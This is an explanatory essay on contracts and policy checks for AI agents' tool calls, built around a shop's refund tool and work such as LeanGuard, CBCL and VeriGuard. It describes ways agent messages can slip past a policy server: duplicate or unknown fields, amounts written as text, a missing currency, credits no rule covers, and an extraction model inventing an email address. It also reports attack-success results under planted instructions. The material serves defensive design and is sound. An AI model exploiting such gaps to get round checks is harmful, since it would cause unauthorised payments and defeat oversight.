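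When signatures are involved, RFC 8785 requires a program to check that received data conforms to I-JSON before canonicalizing it, and to stop if the check fails. The order matters because many parsers silently drop one of two values that share a name, and canonicalizing their output produces a message with no sign of the duplicate.

The canonical form in RFC 8785 has limits that affect money and names. It rounds numbers to 64-bit floating-point precision, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. It leaves text unchanged, so two encodings of the same accented letter stay different. It would also keep both "amount" and "total", because it doesn't restrict which fields a message may have. RFC 8785 is informational, not an Internet standard, but a contract can still require it.

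### Units, required values and versioned categories

If a message gives an amount without a currency, the recipient has to guess the currency. The contract should require both an amount and a currency, with no defaults. It should also express money in whole cents, which the canonical form represents exactly up to about 90 trillion dollars. Decimal prices can cause trouble even without an attacker. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules. Of the 1,702 calls the system stopped in one benchmark, 72 failed because of faults in handling price precision.

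The list of categories needs definitions and a version number. A message that uses the category "refund" should include the list's version number, and a recipient with a different version should reject the message. A version number wouldn't have prevented Llama Guard's large loss of accuracy on data protection cases, but it could have prompted operators to test the guard again before relying on it. Somebody has to maintain the definitions and coordinate each change, which is probably the largest part of the ongoing work a contract requires.

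### A closed set of decisions

The contract should list every decision that a policy server may return and require the enforcement point to treat anything else as a failure. It must also specify which decision applies when no rule covers a call, because a closed list of decisions doesn't settle that. The harness in *Agentao* has exactly three decisions, and the paper states that calls with ambiguous authority fail closed. Yet the published procedure ends by allowing any call that no rule matches, unless the tool's own description requires confirmation. If the shop registered its goodwill credit tool without that requirement and no rule covered it, the credit would go through.

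The contract should specify a separate action for each kind of failure, because a late reply and a malformed request need different fixes. Blocking requests after every failure stops some legitimate work, so the contract should also specify who can release a blocked request and how soon.

### Approval for one exact action

An approval should identify the message it covers, for example by including a hash of the canonical bytes. The policy server must compute this hash from the bytes it evaluated. If it only copies a hash supplied with the request, a match doesn't prove that it evaluated the same message.

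Some approvals also depend on facts outside the message. In LeanGuard, a customer's confirmation applies to one action with particular arguments, one resource, one state of the database and the details the customer saw. It can be used only once. If the order changes before the agent acts, the agent has to ask again, which is safer but can irritate a customer who has already agreed.

Preventing duplicate payments needs similar care. Before the tool runs, LeanGuard records that it has sent the action. If the outcome is unknown, the record stays in place and the system does not retry automatically.

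### A contract for the refund tool

The shop could adopt the following contract for its agent. Every request has exactly six fields:

| Field | Permitted value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| contract | "payout-1" | The edition of this contract |
| request | 20 digits, never reused for another payment | Identifies one payment |
| order | 10 digits | The customer's order |
| kind | "refund" or "credit" | Money returned, or credit that the customer can withdraw as cash |
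| amount | A whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 | Cents or pence |
| currency | "USD" or "GBP" | The currency to pay |

The harness supplies the edition and the request number, and the model supplies the rest. The other terms are:

1. The harness sends the request as I-JSON in the RFC 8785 form. The enforcement point, policy server and payment tool each reject anything else.
2. A payout is any transfer of money or withdrawable credit to a customer. Only the payment tool has credentials to make one, and the enforcement point blocks tools that are not on its list.
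3. The policy server returns ALLOW, DENY or ASK, where ASK sends the request to a person. If any check returns DENY, the payment doesn't go ahead.
4. An approval contains the hash of the request, expires after 60 seconds and works once. The policy server signs it. A person's approval takes the same form, and the approval screen must display all six fields.

Let *a* be the requested amount and *p* the total of all other payouts that the shop has already made or approved for the order, whether refunds or credits. The policy server returns

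- DENY if the order doesn't exist or the currency differs from the order's
- ALLOW if the currency is US dollars and *p* + *a* ≤ 50,000 cents
- ASK in every other case

The payment tool receives the request's bytes *b* and an approval containing the hash *h*. It pays if and only if

*b* is valid, the signature is valid, *h* = hash(*b*), and the approval is unexpired and unused

The failure table completes the contract:

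| What goes wrong | Required action |
|---|---|
| A field is missing, unknown or repeated, or has an invalid value | Block the request and name the field in an error. The agent may send a corrected request |
| Two components use different editions of the contract | Block the request and alert an engineer |
| The policy server doesn't reply within two seconds | Send the same bytes once more, then hold the request for a person |
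| The reply is unreadable or contains any other decision | Treat it as no reply |
| A rule raises an error or the order database is unavailable | The policy server returns ASK and names the failed check |
| Nobody answers an ASK within 24 hours | The request expires without payment, and the harness informs the agent and the manager |
| The approval is expired, used or doesn't match the request | The payment tool refuses and alerts an engineer |
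| The bank doesn't confirm a payment | The payment tool looks up the request number and sends no second payment while the result is unknown |

Writing the contract exposes an ambiguity in the original limit, since "up to 500 dollars" could apply to each refund or to each order. If it applies to each refund, an agent can pay 900 dollars on one order in two parts. This contract applies the limit to each order and counts approved payments that haven't gone out yet, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same allowance.

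The four disagreements from the start of the shop example now end differently:

| Request | Earlier result | Result under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| An amount written as "900 dollars" | The policy server ignored it and the tool paid 900 | The enforcement point rejects the text. If the agent resends it as 90,000 cents, a person decides |
| An amount of 40 and a total of 900 | The policy server approved 40 and the tool paid 900 | The enforcement point rejects the unknown field "total" |
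| 450 with no currency | The tool paid 450 pounds | The enforcement point rejects the request. If the agent adds "GBP", a person decides |
| A goodwill credit of 800 dollars | No rule applied to credits | It counts as a payout, so a person decides |

Checks on the message's form stop the first three. Stopping the fourth depends on someone having decided that credits count. If the shop later issues gift cards through a partner with its own credentials, this contract won't cover them. The contract also makes British customers wait for a person, even for small refunds, until someone sets a limit in pounds.

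### A restricted language for agent messages

The refund contract restricts one message in an existing format. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) proposes a complete message language for agents. Every message belongs to a deterministic context-free language, which guarantees an unambiguous grammar and means an algorithm can decide whether two parsers are equivalent.

CBCL (Common Business Communication Language) has eight basic message types, such as telling and asking. Agents can define further types as templates that expand into the basic ones, and send these definitions to one another as ordinary messages. Before installing a definition, the recipient checks that it contains no recursion, stays within fixed limits on size and depth, and doesn't redefine a basic type.

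O'Connor proved 176 theorems about the language in Lean, including that the parser accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar. A separate Rust version handles a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds, so speed is no obstacle.

Because of this restriction, CBCL can't define a message whose validity depends on the sum of several items, or on whether an identifier matches an earlier message. It could specify the form of a refund request, but the shop would still need a policy server to add up the payouts on an order.

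O'Connor also acknowledges that CBCL does not guarantee agreement about meaning. Whoever defines a new message type can include examples with their expected expansions, and a recipient should check these before claiming to support the type. This check would catch a template that two agents expand differently, but both agents could expand "refund" identically and still disagree about whether it covers goodwill credits.

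Moving components that already exchange JSON to CBCL would require new software on both sides. Strict rules about fields and values would bring much of the benefit for less work, because JSON's grammar was not the main problem in the earlier cases.

### One policy for several enforcement points

Rules can also become inconsistent when several teams keep their own copies. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three teams that maintain a model gateway, an agent's workflow and a filter for MCP calls. Someone changes a safety threshold in two of these components but misses the third.

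One proposal is to write the policy once, in a small language without loops, and compile it into the format that each enforcement point needs. The compiler checks that every input reaches a decision and that every name in the policy refers to something that exists. It also puts the same hash of the source into each output, so operators can detect an outdated copy.

How much the compiler can prove depends on the condition. It can fully analyze exact conditions, such as a user's role or the presence of a keyword. To analyze conditions based on how similar two texts are, it needs assumptions about how the model represents text. It can't analyze conditions that depend on a classifier's judgment, such as a jailbreak detector's, so developers have to test those on examples.

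The hash proves that two files have the same origin, but not that the Python code in one and the TypeScript code in the other give the same answers. Some features are also missing from some outputs. For example, the language can convert competing scores into shares that add up to 1, so that at most one condition applies, but the compiler includes this step for the workflow program LangGraph and not for OpenClaw.

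The same feature silently falls back to the policy's default branch when two conditions tie. Each condition gets a share of one half, but the rule requires more than one half, so neither applies. Chen and colleagues suggest an explicit tie-breaking rule or a compiler warning.

The version for choosing between models is in production, while the versions for agents are prototypes. Chen and colleagues think a single model with one tool and no compliance requirements doesn't justify the extra language and compiler. The refund contract alone wouldn't need them, but a shop with ten agents and several gateways might.

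### Stopping calls with unknown effects

LeanGuard applies a strict rule to incomplete information. Its policies contain permits, requirements and forbids, and it allows a call if and only if

at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable forbid holds, and no relevant rule raises an error

If a forbid policy raises an error, LeanGuard would block the call, whereas Cedar skips the policy. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that LeanGuard's running checker implements the formal definition of its policy language, including this rule about errors.

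They tested it with five Qwen models on 278 customer service tasks. In one condition, a blocked agent received only a notice that its call had not run. In another, it also received the rule the call had broken and a hint.

| | No checker | Denial only | Denial with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
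| Denied actions later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the system runs only calls that its policy allows. The more useful finding is that giving agents a reason reduced repeated attempts and helped them meet the missing requirement. The refund contract therefore returns the name of the faulty field.

In a second benchmark, which included planted instructions, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. That was about 6% of all the calls it stopped there. The 5,792 included 2,728 general shell commands and 1,143 financial trades. Of the trades, 835 were orders to buy or sell at the market price with no price stated, so the checker couldn't calculate how much money was at stake. A contract could require a maximum price with every order, which would give the checker an amount to compare with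 the account's limits.

In this benchmark, the checker reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the completion rate for benign tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents failed 1,918 benign cases with the checker that they solved without it. An unknown effect caused the first block in only 67 of these. In most of the others, the researchers had not granted permission for the changes that the task needed. In finance, however, unknown effects caused the first block in 60 of 149 such cases.

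The proof depends on the information that reaches the checker. Sankar and colleagues assume that the connecting software reports the database correctly and that every important call passes through the checker. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the customer service tests, a language model did this step, and an audit found mistakes such as an approval that left out the customer's limit on the payment.

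### A language model that fills in the policy's inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a more central role. A model first turns a safety request into a Python function and a set of formal conditions. A program verifier then proves that the function meets the conditions. While the agent works, another model call extracts the function's input values from the agent's text.

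An example in the instructions for this extraction shows the risk. The text asks the agent to email one person by address and another, Dona Jhonson, by name. The expected output lists dona@example.com as the second recipient, although that address appears nowhere in the text. Suppose a policy permits only addresses at example.com. The verified function would approve the invented address, and the proof would be correct for that value. But the email tool might look up Dona in its own address book and find a private account.

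VeriGuard uses a model to extract information from an agent's data because that data may be unstructured. It reduced attack success to about zero on one benchmark with each of four models. The benchmark scores combine extraction mistakes with every other kind of error, so they don't establish how reliable the extraction is. Miculicich and colleagues warn that a person must confirm that the generated conditions match the original request.

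For the shop, the policy server should take the amount and order number directly from the tool call. A model could still extract facts that exist only in the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a refund. The server may use such a fact as a reason to block or ask, but not to replace a value in the request.

### Testing whether components agree

A contract needs a shared set of test messages, each with the expected result. Whenever a component changes, it should run the same set. The tests should compare both whether each component accepts a message and what values it extracts. For the refund contract, the set would include totals of 50,000 and 50,001 cents, a case for each missing field, repeated fields, and names outside the list. RFC 8785 includes sample numbers and field names for testing canonicalization.

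Developers can also generate many messages, send each one to all the components and flag any that they handle differently. This method, called differential testing, needs no expected answers, but it misses errors that the components share. O'Connor used it to compare CBCL's Rust parser with one extracted from the Lean proofs. The same comparison can be run on recorded traffic. Sankar and colleagues replayed their customer service runs in Lean and reproduced all 7,720 decisions.

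If 10,000 randomly chosen messages produce no difference, the true rate of differences among such messages is probably below 0.03%, by the formula used earlier for attacks that a control never let through. This is weak evidence about how often an attacker's messages would produce a difference, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random.

The program in *Certified Splitting* can check how tokenizers divide text by proof instead of by sampling. It covers tokenizers that always take the longest match and whose tokens form regular languages. Comparing which inputs different tokenizers can process may take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

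Such a proof covers only where tokens begin and end. If both programs mark off 900 as one token, but one treats it as a number and the other as text, the method reports no difference. It also doesn't cover the way language models usually divide text, by merging pairs of characters in a ranked order. Questions about nesting, field names and the meaning of a refund need other methods.

The shop can add a check that doesn't depend on any parser in the path. Each day, an accountant's program can compare the bank's list of payments with the signed approvals. It would find a 900-dollar payment that was approved for 40 dollars, even if every test had missed the cause, but only after the money was gone.

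### Parts that standards already supply

Several elements of the refund contract appear in existing specifications: I-JSON (which is on the IETF's standards track), MCP's rule that headers and body must match, and AuthZEN's required decision. O'Connor has written an Internet-Draft, a proposal in the IETF's format, for sending CBCL messages.

Each covers a different part of the path. AuthZEN standardizes the decision but not the categories behind it, and the MCP rule keeps two copies of a message consistent without defining what a refund is. A shop that adopted all of them would still have to write its own failure table and decide how to count goodwill credits.

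### Objections to strict contracts

Strict rules can break systems that already work. Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, wrote that in a perfect world the JSON standard would forbid repeated names, "but we can't". He suggested that parsers either reject them or always keep the last value. A 2013 message to an IETF mailing list on signed JSON made a similar proposal and noted that most lenient libraries already kept the last value. That rule would remove the ambiguity only if every component followed it, because a single parser that kept the first value could still read the same data differently.

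A contract between a few components is easier to tighten than JSON as a whole. The shop controls its harness, policy server and payment tool, and it can log violations for a few weeks before blocking them. LeanGuard's results suggest that agents can also correct themselves after a clear error. A checker could propose a correction too. For 88 of 252 calls denied because of a wrong value, Sankar and colleagues' software found a nearby call that the policy allowed, usually in about 2 milliseconds. They ran this search only after the sessions had ended. A permitted call may still not be what the customer wants, so the agent should submit it as a new request rather than have the checker substitute it silently.

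Protocols also need a way to add fields. Many let recipients ignore fields they don't recognize, which allows gradual upgrades. It is harmless to ignore a display note but dangerous to ignore a field that changes the amount or adds a condition. A contract can mark which new fields older recipients may ignore and require a new edition for the rest. The shop would upgrade the policy server and payment tool to accept both editions before letting the harness send the new one.

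A shared parser also spreads any bug to every component that uses it, which is especially harmful if the bug lets an attacker crash or take over the parser. A shared misreading does less harm, because the tool then acts on the same wrong value that the policy server checked. The shop could run a second, independent parser and block any request on which the two differ. That would catch more errors, but it would also block legitimate requests whenever either parser had a fault. Similarly, compiling every rule from one source sends a mistaken limit to all the enforcement points at once. Operators can reduce this risk by trying a new policy on a small, separate copy of the whole system.

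The strongest objection is that nobody can specify meaning completely. A model can send a valid request for the wrong order, and a new product can create a kind of payment that no category covers. The contract can require that unfamiliar cases go to a person, but it can't define every case that should count as unfamiliar. No field in the refund request records whether the kettle really arrived broken. A guard model or a person has to judge that from the customer's messages, and the contract can only ensure that their approval applies to the refund the tool then pays.
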